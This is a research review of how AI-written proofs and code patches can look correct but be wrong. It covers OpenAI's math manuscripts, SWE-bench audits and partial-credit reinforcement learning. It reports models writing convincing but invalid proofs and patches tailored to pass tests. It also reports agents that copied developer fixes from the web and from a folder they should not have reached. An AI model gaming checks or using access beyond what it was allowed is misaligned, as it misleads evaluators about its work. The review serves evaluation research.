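Unlike olympiad problems, research results have no known solutions or marking scheme, and models can now produce them faster than people can read them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that OpenAI estimated each result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, and warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

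OpenAI withdrew three of 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Even a wrong sign can ruin a proof, because if the argument needs a quantity to be positive and it is negative, everything that follows from it may fail. Lean, a program that checks proofs, would reject the step with the wrong sign.

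Three withdrawals out of 722 papers is about 0.4%. That figure counts only the mistakes that somebody found and OpenAI acted on within a day, so it isn't an error rate. The released papers also can't show how often the model's failed attempts came close. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so the release covers fewer than a tenth of them.

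People already disagreed about who was responsible for the checking. In August, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) quoted mathematicians who wanted OpenAI to follow the same academic standards that they must. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of its results and met the standards expected of human mathematicians.

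Another language model could do some of the checking, but it can misjudge what is right. Yuan and colleagues showed four models Lean theorems that look like nonsense but that Lean accepts because of odd conventions, such as treating the first item of an empty list of numbers as 0. GPT-5.5 predicted that Lean would accept 58% of the theorems. DeepSeek V4 Pro predicted this for only 4%, even though it explained what the theorems meant almost perfectly. The test used Lean code, not written proofs, but it shows that a model can understand a statement and still misjudge whether it passes a formal check.

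### Proofs that assume their conclusion

Written proofs can look plausible but assume the conclusion at some step, a kind of near miss that Lean rules out. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Demski (2025) describes getting such proofs when asking models for help with mathematical research.

In a made-up example, someone tries to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even by writing, "Let m + n = 2c for some whole number c. Then half of m + n is a whole number, so m + n is even." Both sentences sound like mathematics, and the second follows from the first, but the first already assumes that m + n is even. In Lean, the proof would have to show where c comes from, and none of the available facts provides it. The author could write `sorry` in place of the missing step, but Lean would flag it.

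Demski found this pattern surprising. A model that had learned to write valid steps should produce mostly valid steps, perhaps with a few accidental mistakes, and then fail to reach the conclusion. Many failed Lean proofs look like this. The written proofs instead reached the conclusion through an invalid step. Demski suspects that training favours convincing answers over correct ones when the two conflict. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs were good enough to fool Demski for a while, and the holes in proofs by OpenAI's o1 took even longer to find.

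These are one researcher's impressions of models from 2024, and current models are much better at mathematics. Demski worries more about research that nobody can check quickly. The post starts from John Wentworth's argument that such research is the most likely path to an AI catastrophe. In his scenario, a laboratory asks an AI how to make much more powerful systems safe, gets an answer that looks right but isn't, and goes ahead. Demski concludes that safety researchers should help make models more reliable, even if this also makes them more capable.

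One commenter objected that an AI that produces plausible nonsense is just weak. If its ideas about safety only sound good, its ideas for improving itself should have the same flaw, and it would never become dangerous. Demski answered that feedback is faster for improvements than for safety measures. Researchers can quickly test whether a change makes a model perform better and discard it if it doesn't, but they may not learn for months or years that a safety measure was flawed. Training would also reduce errors mostly where feedback is quick, so a model could be good at short-term improvements and still be unreliable about long-term effects.

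The same commenter argued that it hardly matters whether an AI fails by giving a convincing wrong answer or admitting it doesn't know, because people will build more powerful systems anyway. Demski thinks it matters a great deal, but concedes that this depends on laboratories taking notice when their own AI is unsure. The mathematical evidence can't settle that, but it does support the narrower point that a wrong proof does more harm than a missing one if people build on it.

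A colleague of Demski's predicted that the next models would make mistakes so subtle that only a team of mathematicians could find them. Demski replied that one could ask the model for a version of the proof that a computer can check, and count the attempt as a failure if the model can't provide one.

This was ambitious in early 2025 but is now often practical, given what h1 can prove. It will still reject some good proofs. MathAdv's general models solved many problems in words that they couldn't prove in Lean, and Mathlib lacks the definitions needed for some fields. For example, one MathAdv problem about curved spaces can't be stated in Lean yet because Mathlib doesn't define the kinds of curvature involved.

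The formal statement may also be faulty, like the two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. Moalla and colleagues found several such statements in the collection of open conjectures when their system quickly disproved them. The Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture, for example, was missing a condition. An error that makes a statement slightly too weak is harder to notice than one that allows a quick disproof of a famous theorem, because a quick proof of the weaker statement could pass for a success.

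### Do near misses fade only where checking is cheap?

Easy verification clearly helps, but it isn't enough. All the systems in MathAdv worked on theorems that Lean can check, and even the best system failed on more than three quarters of them. Tactic scores based on Lean's feedback brought only small gains. The large gains came from capable models revising their proofs in response to Lean's error messages, sometimes hundreds of times.

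It is less clear that easy checking is necessary. The gold-medal proofs of 2025 and OpenAI's manuscripts are in ordinary language, and they are much better than the proofs models wrote in early 2025. Some of this skill may have carried over from training on problems whose answers a program can check. The results can't show whether it did, because they don't separate the effects of different kinds of training.

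Written proofs also make it hard to tell whether near misses have become rarer or only harder to spot. Demski took longer to find the holes in o1's proofs than in earlier ones, and a reader with less time might have taken this for progress. Researchers could test which is true by translating a random sample of written proofs that experts had accepted into Lean and counting how many need a new idea, rather than a few extra lines, to pass the check.

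## Software patches that pass the tests but are wrong

Unlike Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step is valid, a test suite checks a program on a limited number of inputs and can therefore accept a near miss. Audits of SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, suggest that this happens often, though their estimates of the rate differ.

### How SWE-bench scores a patch

Each of the 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench is based on an issue, a problem that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and a developer later fixed. The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. Most audits use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers checked for fairness in 2024.

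OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests that decide the score. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the fix, to check that nothing else has broken. The model sees neither set, and its patch must pass every test in both.

A made-up function shows how a wrong patch can do that:

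```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

Suppose the issue is that `is_leap(1900)` returns True, although 1900 was not a leap year. The tests check that 1900 now gives False, and that 2023 and 2024 still give False and True. All three of these patches pass:

| Patch | New condition | First wrong answer after 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| A | `year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0` | 2000 |
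| B | `year % 4 == 0 and year != 1900` | 2100 |
| C | `year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)` | None |

Patch A implements most of the calendar rule but omits the part that makes every fourth century year a leap year, so it is wrong about 2000. Patch B only adds an exception for the year in the issue, but it is right about every year from 1901 to 2099. More tests in that range would favor Patch B, even though it is further from the real rule.

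### The tests that SWE-bench leaves out

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer changed when fixing the issue. The old `is_leap` handled 2000 correctly, so another file in the project might well contain a test that patch A breaks, but SWE-bench wouldn't run it.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, measured the effect of this omission. They took all 877 patches that SWE-bench Verified had accepted from three systems, and ran every test file in each project on them. They counted a patch as wrong if any test passed with the developer's fix but failed with the patch. They ignored tests of formatting, and repeated the deciding tests 20 times with the developer's fix to exclude unreliable ones.

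By this standard, 68 of the accepted patches (7.8%) were wrong. One of them changed how Django, a web framework, writes session data in an older format. It passed the selected tests but failed another test that reads this data back.

### Tests that tell two patches apart

A patch can pass all of a project's tests and still be wrong, so Wang and colleagues built a tool called PatchDiff that looks for differences between a patch and the developer's fix. It works in four steps:

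1. It runs the project's tests and records which functions lead to the changed code. It picks up to ten that the tests call directly, preferring those with the shortest route to the change.
2. It gives both patches and the surrounding code to a language model, GPT-4o mini, and asks for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
3. If a test fails with both patches, the model gets two chances to repair it.
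4. It runs each test 20 times with each patch, and keeps the test only if it passes all 20 runs with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

| System | Score on SWE-bench Verified | Score after running all developer tests | Accepted patches that PatchDiff flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 62.2% | 57.0% | 91 of 311 |
| LearnByInteract | 60.2% | 55.6% | 97 of 301 |
| OpenHands | 53.0% | 49.2% | 72 of 265 |

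PatchDiff flagged 260 patches, 215 of which had passed all the developers' tests. But a different patch isn't necessarily wrong. If patch C raised an error for the year 0 and another patch returned True, the issue wouldn't determine which was right.

The researchers therefore judged 77 of the flagged patches by hand. One researcher read the issue, both patches and the test results, and discussed unclear cases with another. They found 22 patches wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51. One of the undecided patches changed how Matplotlib saves a figure to a file. When the figure was reloaded, its drawing surface was empty with the patch but available with the developer's fix, and the issue didn't mention the drawing surface.

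If the same share holds for all 260 flagged patches, about 74 of them are wrong. Another 23 patches failed the developers' tests but were not flagged by PatchDiff, which brings the total to 97 of 877, or 11%. By this estimate, the three systems' scores were 6.4 points too high on average (the paper's abstract gives 6.2). The estimate treats all the undecided patches as correct. If they were all wrong, the share would be about 31%.

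The 22 wrong patches contained four kinds of error:

| Kind of error | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks something that worked | 11 | Removes a needed safety check |
| Fixes only some cases | 6 | A setting between 0 and 1 still causes an error for some values |
| Adds an unrelated change that does harm | 3 | Repeats a line, so a list contains duplicates |
| Contains a plain coding mistake | 2 | Refers to a type of error that the code never defines |

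Patch A would belong in the first group, because the old code was right about 2000. Patch B would belong in the second.

The removed safety check comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating the ordinary point (1, 2) raised the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". The fault was in how the check recognised imaginary numbers. CodeStory's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the mistaken error but also let the library accept points with imaginary coordinates.

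### "Plausible" patches before language models

This problem is older than language models. In automated program repair, systems generate many candidate fixes and keep those that pass a project's tests. Researchers call such a patch "plausible" and reserve "correct" for one that does what it should. Wang and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Martinez and colleagues, who judged 84 plausible patches by hand and found only 11 correct. In the same year, Qi and colleagues found that most plausible patches from earlier systems only deleted the functionality that was failing the tests.

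*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and adds that novice programmers also wrote patches that passed the available tests but failed others. The older systems used the tests to search for a fix, but on SWE-bench the tests are hidden, so wrong patches are less likely to result from deleting whatever the tests check.

### Audits with stronger tests and human reviewers

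*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. The top 30 systems had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

In the first stage, GPT-5 wrote tests for code that the fix affects, including lines that no test had reached. In the second, it wrote deliberately wrong versions of the fix that passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to catch them. In one case, the real fix made a file reader accept the word "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case, but a wrong version accepted only "NO" and "no". The first stage lowered scores by an average of 11.3 points, and both stages together lowered them by 14.6. Tests must therefore check the right behaviour as well as reach the code.

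The researchers examined 100 of the rejected patches and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes. But stronger tests can be too strict. The researchers corrected such tests in 53 of the 500 tasks before reporting these results, and some may remain.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, looked at 55 Django patches that they counted as wrong, 52 of them because they failed the new tests. A language model judged that the issue required the tested behaviour in only 6 of those 52 cases. The issue did not require it in 32, and 14 were unclear. No person checked these judgments, but they suggest that the 19.8% includes many acceptable patches.

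Project maintainers apply a broader standard. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of human fixes that the projects had already adopted, but even after an adjustment for this strictness, they would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some rejections were for poor style, so the rejection rate is not the share of patches that behave wrongly. Unlike human contributors, the models also had no chance to respond to comments.

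Scores can also be too low. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

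In that audit, OpenAI's human reviewers judged that the main problem in 9.4% of tasks was tests that let incomplete fixes pass. Using their own method, Yu and colleagues found at least one wrongly accepted patch in 97 of 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks (65%). The rates differ partly because OpenAI's reviewers saw only tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, while Yu and colleagues chose tasks that at least one system had solved.

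### Do better models write fewer wrong patches?

The best evidence comes from Le, Shi and Xing's *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026). They collected 112 security-related bugs and gave three Claude models the same tools and instructions. The first check ran the input that triggers the bug, and the second ran the test that the project's developers had added with their own fix.

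| Model | Patches that pass the first check | Share of those that fail the developers' test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 32.7% |

The share fell only with the newest model. With about 100 passing patches per model, a drop of 11 points could still be chance.

Results from Yu and colleagues point weakly in the same direction. They tested 29 models with the same simple agent program. The stronger tests rejected 21% to 23% of the accepted patches from each of the four highest-scoring models, and 22% to 34% from each of the rest. These percentages are each model's fall in score divided by its original score. The comparison may understate the improvement, because better models also solve harder tasks, where mistakes are probably more likely.

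The number of wrong patches can rise even if the share of accepted patches that are wrong falls. The stronger tests rejected 12 patches by Llama 4 Scout that the original tests had accepted, and 82 by Claude Opus 4.5. On the original tests, Scout solved 8% of tasks and Opus solved 74.4%. Anyone who adopted every patch that passed the original tests would get far more wrong patches from Opus, along with far more good ones.

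These figures all compare finished models. No study appears to have measured the share at successive checkpoints of one model, so it is unknown whether models go through a stage of producing plausible but wrong patches before they produce correct ones.

### Honest near misses and patches made for the tests

Patch A looks like an honest near miss by a programmer who knows most of the rule, while Patch B looks written to pass the test. Their test results are identical, so we need other evidence to tell them apart.

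What the model could see is one kind of evidence. A model can't tailor its patch to hidden tests, but issues often include the failing example, and the tests often check it. A model could therefore write Patch B after seeing only the issue.

The code itself also offers clues. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026), a study of tests that reproduce bugs, deliberately generates wrong patches by copying common ways a bad fix passes. It targets tests that only look for an error message, tests that use one particular input, and tests that a similar but wrong operation can satisfy, such as >= in place of >. A patch that names the tested input, as B does, is suspicious. A patch that silences an error is harder to judge. CodeStory's SymPy patch silenced an error without access to the tests, and may simply reflect a wrong diagnosis.

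An omission is usually more innocent. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a Django task in which changing how one function escapes special characters also required changing another that processes web addresses. A patch without the second change passes because the tests never run the second function.

Evaluators can also try inputs close to the tested one. Patch B fails on 1800 and 2100, which suggests it has no rule about centuries. Patch A gets both right and fails only where the rule has a further exception.

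The record of a model's work matters most when the model has found the answer rather than worked it out. Le and colleagues describe one agent that found the developer's fix on the web, another that found a matching earlier fix in the project's history, and a third that read the developer's fix in a folder it should not have been able to access. The patches in the first two cases passed both the crash check and the developers' test. Exploiting a benchmark can thus produce a patch that works but is little evidence of the model's skill, and no test of the patch would reveal this.

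The most direct evidence is an experiment that changes what the model can see. Wu and colleagues describe one in which models revised their patches using feedback from generated tests, and researchers then ran the benchmark's hidden tests:

| Model | Pass the visible tests at first | Of those, fail the hidden tests | Pass the visible tests after revision | Of those, fail the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
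| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 50 (21.8%) | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 58 (33.0%) | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

Revision produced 22 more passing patches for each model, but also 14 and 13 more, respectively, that failed the hidden tests. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because a model that keeps changing its patch until the visible tests pass may stop at the first version that passes, whether or not it is correct.

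Yu and colleagues suggest that rewarding models for passing tests during training encourages shallow patches. This is possible, but they did not compare models trained with and without such rewards, and incomplete skill could also explain most of the errors they classified.

### Ways to strengthen a cheap check

The simplest improvement is to run all of a project's existing tests. This requires no new tests, although a full run can take a lot of computation in a large project. Checking that the scoring software parses the test results correctly also helps. Wu and colleagues report that in one audit, correcting this software alone changed the outcome for 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified.

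Adding generated tests covers more behaviour, and Yu and colleagues did so for about $2.50 per task, or $1,250 for the whole benchmark. But the new tests can accept wrong patches or reject correct ones. In another benchmark that Wu and colleagues review, the best generator's tests distinguished the faulty code from the developer's fix in 59% of tasks. Only 9% of tasks had tests that also accepted every sampled patch labelled correct and rejected every one labelled wrong.

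If a correct version exists, a computer can quickly compare its outputs with a patch's on many inputs. Comparing patches A and C on every year from 1 to 2400, for example, would show that they give different answers for 2000. But nobody has a correct version when an issue is new, so this method works mainly for auditing benchmarks. Checking a known property can sometimes replace comparison with a correct version. For example, any 400 consecutive years contain 97 leap years, but patch A gives only 96.

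Some tests should be hidden from the model. Wu and colleagues count a test as independent only if both its content and its results stay hidden until the final patch is chosen, because repeated pass-or-fail results can also guide the search for a patch.

Review can catch errors that nobody wrote a test for. Shen and colleagues had three Claude models review 55 wrong and 35 correct patches at three levels of effort. The best setting, Opus 5.5 at high effort, cost 12 cents per review and rejected 30 of the wrong patches and 2 of the correct ones. If one patch in six is wrong before review, about one in 11 of the patches Opus accepts will still be wrong. Haiku 5.5, also at high effort, cost less than a cent per review and rejected 27 wrong patches and 4 correct ones.

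Human reviewers are slower and don't always agree. In a study that Wu and colleagues cite, five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 62% of them. Reviewing a random sample of accepted patches is still a practical way to estimate how many are wrong. If reviewers find that 20 of 100 sampled patches are wrong, the true share is probably between 13% and 29%. That range is too wide to rank two similar models, but it is enough to show that the tests need improvement.

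## Partial credit on a puzzle the model could not solve

Although a test suite can wrongly accept a nearly correct program, partial success on its tests can be useful during training because it gives a model something to improve while none of its programs is fully correct. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used tests this way to teach a model to solve a type of puzzle that it had failed on every attempt.

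### Robots with coloured tape

The puzzle comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape, a row of colours that can each be red, blue, yellow or green (R, B, Y or G). The factories contain two kinds of machine. A puller removes the colour at the front of the tape and sends the robot along a route that depends on that colour. A painter adds a colour to the end. A factory accepts a robot by sending it to the exit and rejects it by sending it nowhere or round an endless loop.

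Sun and colleagues turned the game into a small programming language and wrote 14 families of problems for it as part of a collection called DELTA. Solutions to the original game existed only as images on old websites, and the syntax was new, so no model could have learned it from existing text. The prompt explains the rules and gives one short example.

The main experiment uses a family of tasks called HAS, in which the model must write a factory that accepts a tape if it contains a given run of colours, such as BRRR, anywhere. After a puller removes a colour, only the robot's position in the factory records it, so a solution needs one puller for each stage of a match. The table compares a program for BRRR that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open language model with four billion weights, wrote before training with one it wrote after. The table leaves out the extra pullers that handle yellow and green.

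| Puller | Matched so far | If the next colour is B (before → after training) | If the next colour is R (before → after training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | Nothing | s1 → s1 | Reject → s0 |
| s1 | B | Reject → s1 | s2 → s2 |
| s2 | BR | Reject → s1 | s3 → s3 |
| s3 | BRR | Reject → s1 | Accept → accept |

The first program follows the right plan, but it accepts only tapes that begin with BRRR. It rejects BBRRR at the second blue, although the model's explanation lists that tape as accepted. The program as listed in the paper also lacks the keyword that declares each machine a puller. The second program goes back to an earlier stage when a partial match fails. If the tape runs out, the robot circles forever, which counts as a rejection.

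### Three ways to reward the same model

Before training, Qwen3-4B solved none of the 100 test problems, even with 128 tries at each. Sun and colleagues trained it with GRPO on 742 other HAS problems. At each step the model wrote 16 programs for each of 48 problems, or 768 in all.

With binary reward alone, the model made no progress, because groups in which every program fails give GRPO no signal.

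With pass-rate reward alone, the model improved at first, but the reward levelled off after about 100 steps, when fewer than 0.01% of the programs were fully correct.

The third method started with pass-rate reward and then switched to binary reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. The rate then rose abruptly to nearly 100%, and the trained model also solved the test problems.

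Sun and colleagues call this jump grokking. In modular addition, the network had memorised its training answers long before the jump, but here the model was failing on the training problems too. The same pattern appeared with Nemotron-14B, a larger model from another family, and on REGEX, a second family of Manufactoria puzzles, where performance later collapsed when training continued.

### What the pass rate supplies

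A small calculation shows how partial credit can help. Suppose the tests for BRRR were all 256 red-and-blue tapes of length eight (the real tests may be quite different). The table starts with a program that rejects everything, followed by the untrained model's plan in valid syntax, and then that plan with its four wrong routes repaired one at a time.

| Program | Tapes sorted correctly | Pass-rate reward | Binary reward |
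|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects every tape | 177 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Accepts only tapes that begin with BRRR | 193 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Also skips reds at the start | 208 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Also allows a repeated blue | 234 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Also recovers from a blue after BR | 251 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Also recovers from a blue after BRR | 256 | 1 | 1 |

Each repair raises the pass rate, but only the last one earns any binary reward. The first phase may therefore teach the model to write valid programs with most of the right routes, until it happens to write a fully correct one.

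One possible reason the pass rate isn't enough on its own is that it reinforces near misses almost as strongly as perfect programs. In a group of 16 programs where eight are broken and score 0, seven score 0.98 and one is perfect, pass-rate reward gives the perfect program an advantage of +1.04 and the near misses +0.99. Binary reward gives the perfect program +3.87 and all the others −0.26. Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their result that the pass rate helps at the start and binary reward is needed later.

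A rising partial score can also give a false impression of progress. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and gave some credit to programs that compiled but failed verification. The 2026 paper reports that the model quickly learned to earn more reward, but cautions that this alone doesn't show that it got better at writing verified programs.

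### Why the rise looks sudden

A long plateau and a sharp rise don't require a sudden change inside the model. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a simplified equation for GRPO with binary reward. If the verifier makes no mistakes and s is the share of correct answers, the equation becomes

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \eta\,[s(1-s)]^{3/2}$$

where η sets the speed of learning. Progress is very slow when s is close to 0. By this equation, going from 0.01% to 1% takes more than four times as long as going from 1% to 99%. A graph of the success rate would show a plateau followed by a jump, although the same smooth rule applies throughout.

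The equation describes average behaviour, but luck matters when successes are this rare. At a rate of 0.01%, the model would write one correct program about every 13 steps. (The paper also gives a looser limit of 1% for the first phase, which would allow up to seven per step.)

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studied this element of luck in a text game where a familiar tool, such as a key, sometimes stops working and the player has to switch to another. In 210 training runs with different degrees of rarity, 138 models learned to switch for none of the nine rules, 53 for all nine, and only 19 for some.

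The best predictor of a run's success was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. A run had even odds of success when that number was about 35, although this threshold is specific to the game and the training method. At one level of rarity, no run succeeded with the original amount of training, but 15 of 20 did with four or eight times as much. A run with binary reward may therefore fail only because training was too short. For Sun and colleagues' model, the pass-rate phase may have made successes common enough for binary reward to work in a run of practical length, given that a thousand steps took about three days on 16 high-end processors.

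### Replay, feedback and easier puzzles

Sun and colleagues tried to shorten the plateau with experience replay. They saved the model's correct solutions and added up to three of them to the group when the same problem came up again. The jump came earlier, but the rise after it was slower, probably because the saved solutions came from earlier versions of the model.

They also tried showing the model the tests it had failed and letting it continue its answer. Combined with replay, this also made the jump happen earlier, but training became less stable. The model often kept its wrong program even when given the feedback.

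A curriculum of easier puzzles could replace the pass-rate phase, but only if the puzzles were related to the target. The model first learned three basic families and then one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. It mastered HAS after learning REGEX, in which the factory must recognise patterns such as one or more copies of RBR. Both families require keeping track of a partial match. The model's performance on HAS stayed low after it learned COMPR, in which the factory must treat the tape as a binary number and compare it with a threshold.

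Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found a similar result on a different puzzle. The model had to find a path through a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten nodes each, and at first it never succeeded. It learned to do so after they added networks with five branches of five nodes to the training data. Networks with only two branches didn't help, because the model learned to explore two branches and stop. Networks with very short branches didn't help either, because the model could solve them by looking up a single link.

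In the same study, two methods that reward intermediate steps failed. They score a step by how much it changes the chance of eventually reaching a correct answer. If the model never reaches one, that chance is zero before and after every step, so no step earns a reward. Using a stronger model's chance of success instead did provide a signal, but training with it produced degenerate, repetitive text. The pass rate can provide a signal without a stronger model because a program can pass some tests even if the model never writes a fully correct one.

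Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, offer a theoretical explanation of why the spacing of difficulty matters. The chance of getting every step right falls steeply as problems get longer. For 20 steps, it is roughly 0.004% if each step succeeds 60% of the time and 36% if each succeeds 95% of the time. Shorter problems still provide a training signal at the lower rate, and practising them raises the success rate per step on longer ones. If the next problems are much longer, the model stops improving on them until that rate is very high. Huang and colleagues saw this in multiplication, where a gradual range of number lengths produced steady progress and large gaps between lengths produced plateaus and jumps.

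The pass-rate phase doesn't work on every puzzle. In the PREPEND family, a factory must put a sequence of colours such as BR at the front of the tape, but painters can add colours only at the end. One solution is to paint a yellow marker, then B and R, and then move every colour in front of the marker to the back. When Sun and colleagues trained the model on this family, its pass rate rose a little and levelled off, and no program was fully correct. The same switch of rewards has also failed on ordinary programming problems.

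### Transfer in the bouncing-ball tasks

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on another part of DELTA to see how far a newly learned skill extends. The model had to write programs that predict the position of a ball bouncing inside a polygon. The training data had 1,000 basic problems from each of six families, with features such as a rotating container, gravity or several balls. The model could already solve a few of these problems, so binary reward was enough. Its success rate on the training problems jumped to about 70% near step 200.

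| Test problems | Programs that passed every test after training |
|---|---|
| Basic, as in training | 70–85% |
| Easy | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | Under 10% |
| Two trained features combined | 60–70% |
| Special periodic paths | Near 0% |

The result on the combined problems is the most encouraging, since the untrained model solved almost none of them. Sun and colleagues suggest that code makes combination easier because a program can merge two pieces of a simulation. The scores may include some near misses, because the paper's appendix gives a default error tolerance of 50 pixels.

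In the periodic problems, the ball starts in a way that makes it bounce back and forth along a repeating path. An accurate general simulator would predict these paths without knowing that they repeat, so the model's failure on them suggests that its programs were less general than their other scores imply, unless the different test format caused the trouble. Sun and colleagues instead see the failure as a sign that the model can't discover a new kind of solution.

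These tests don't show whether the HAS skill transfers, because they involve a separately trained model.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities "remains debated" (*What RL Brings to Reasoning*, 2026). The best-known case that it mainly makes existing ones more reliable is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025). They compared models before and after training on mathematics, code and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the originals overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

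The original models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. When Yue and colleagues read the original model's answers to 25 grade-school problems that it rarely got right, they found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. The original models also gave high probability to the trained models' solutions, although this check covered only two problems. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's written solutions solved problems that the original could not.

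A more recent comparison of 20 released models, *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), is consistent with this. It found that most of the models' gains came from finishing within the length limit or solving familiar problems more often. Problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points.

HAS is a clear exception by Yue and colleagues' own measure, because the success rate rose from zero in 128 tries to nearly 100%. It doesn't refute their findings about the models they tested, and they leave open whether better exploration or longer training could produce new abilities. Most training mixes many kinds of problems and has no pass-rate phase chosen to suit one hard family of problems.

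Zero successes in 12,800 attempts is also consistent with a true success rate of about 0.02%. Yue and colleagues point out that even random text would contain a right answer given astronomically many attempts, so any cutoff for how many failures prove an ability is absent is arbitrary.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, argue that the limits Yue and colleagues found come from sparse rewards, which a model earns only for complete success. They trained models on two narrow tasks and compared these with dense rewards, which give partial credit:

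| Task | Before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One problem from the AIME competition | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Reproducing a film quotation exactly | 0.5% | 10.0% | 48.8% |

This is strong evidence that partial credit can keep a training run from stalling, but weaker evidence that it gives a model new abilities. At these starting rates, 128 attempts would give a 99% chance of at least one correct answer to the AIME problem and a 46% chance of at least one exact quotation. Models that started at 0% never produced an exact match with either reward.

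The AIME problem also shows how a model can get stuck on a near miss. It asks for the number of pairs of whole numbers from −100 to 100 that satisfy

$$12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$$

The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), which gives 67 pairs from one factor and 51 from the other. Both sets include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. A model that counts (0, 0) twice answers 118, which earned 0.6 under the dense reward. Clay and colleagues first trained one model not to give the right answer. It then rose to an average reward of about 0.6 without ever answering 117. They interpret this as the model relearning the intermediate steps, but a model that always answered 118 would earn the same reward.

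### Has the model learned an algorithm?

The program for BRRR in the first table is an algorithm, since it gives the right verdict on every tape. The jump in the model's score can't show whether the model has learned an algorithm for writing such programs.

BRRR is an easy case because a broken match always goes back to s0 or s1. For BRBRR, a blue after BRBR should send the robot back only to the stage where BRB has matched, because the last three colours already form the start of a new match. A model that had only learned to return to s1 after an unexpected blue would write a factory that wrongly rejects BRBRBRR. The near-perfect test score suggests the model handles at least some patterns like this, but Sun and colleagues don't report results by type of pattern.

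Researchers could test the model on patterns that overlap themselves and on patterns longer than any in training. They wouldn't need to rely on sample tapes, because a factory without painters is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, and a computer can prove whether two such machines accept exactly the same tapes.

Researchers could test whether the skill arrived suddenly by measuring the probability the model assigns to a known correct program at checkpoints from the 450-step plateau. If that probability rose steadily, the jump would mostly be an effect of scoring whole programs, as in the simplified equation. They could also look inside the network for a signal that tracks how much of a pattern would still match after a wrong colour, then alter that signal to see whether the program changes as predicted.

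The original model's failed answer already described the right kind of machine, so part of the difficulty may have been the unfamiliar notation. To help settle whether the ability was new, researchers could ask the original model for the same machine in Python and translate the result mechanically into Manufactoria. If the translated programs worked, training would mainly have taught the model to express a method it already had.

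## Partial credit on ordinary programming problems

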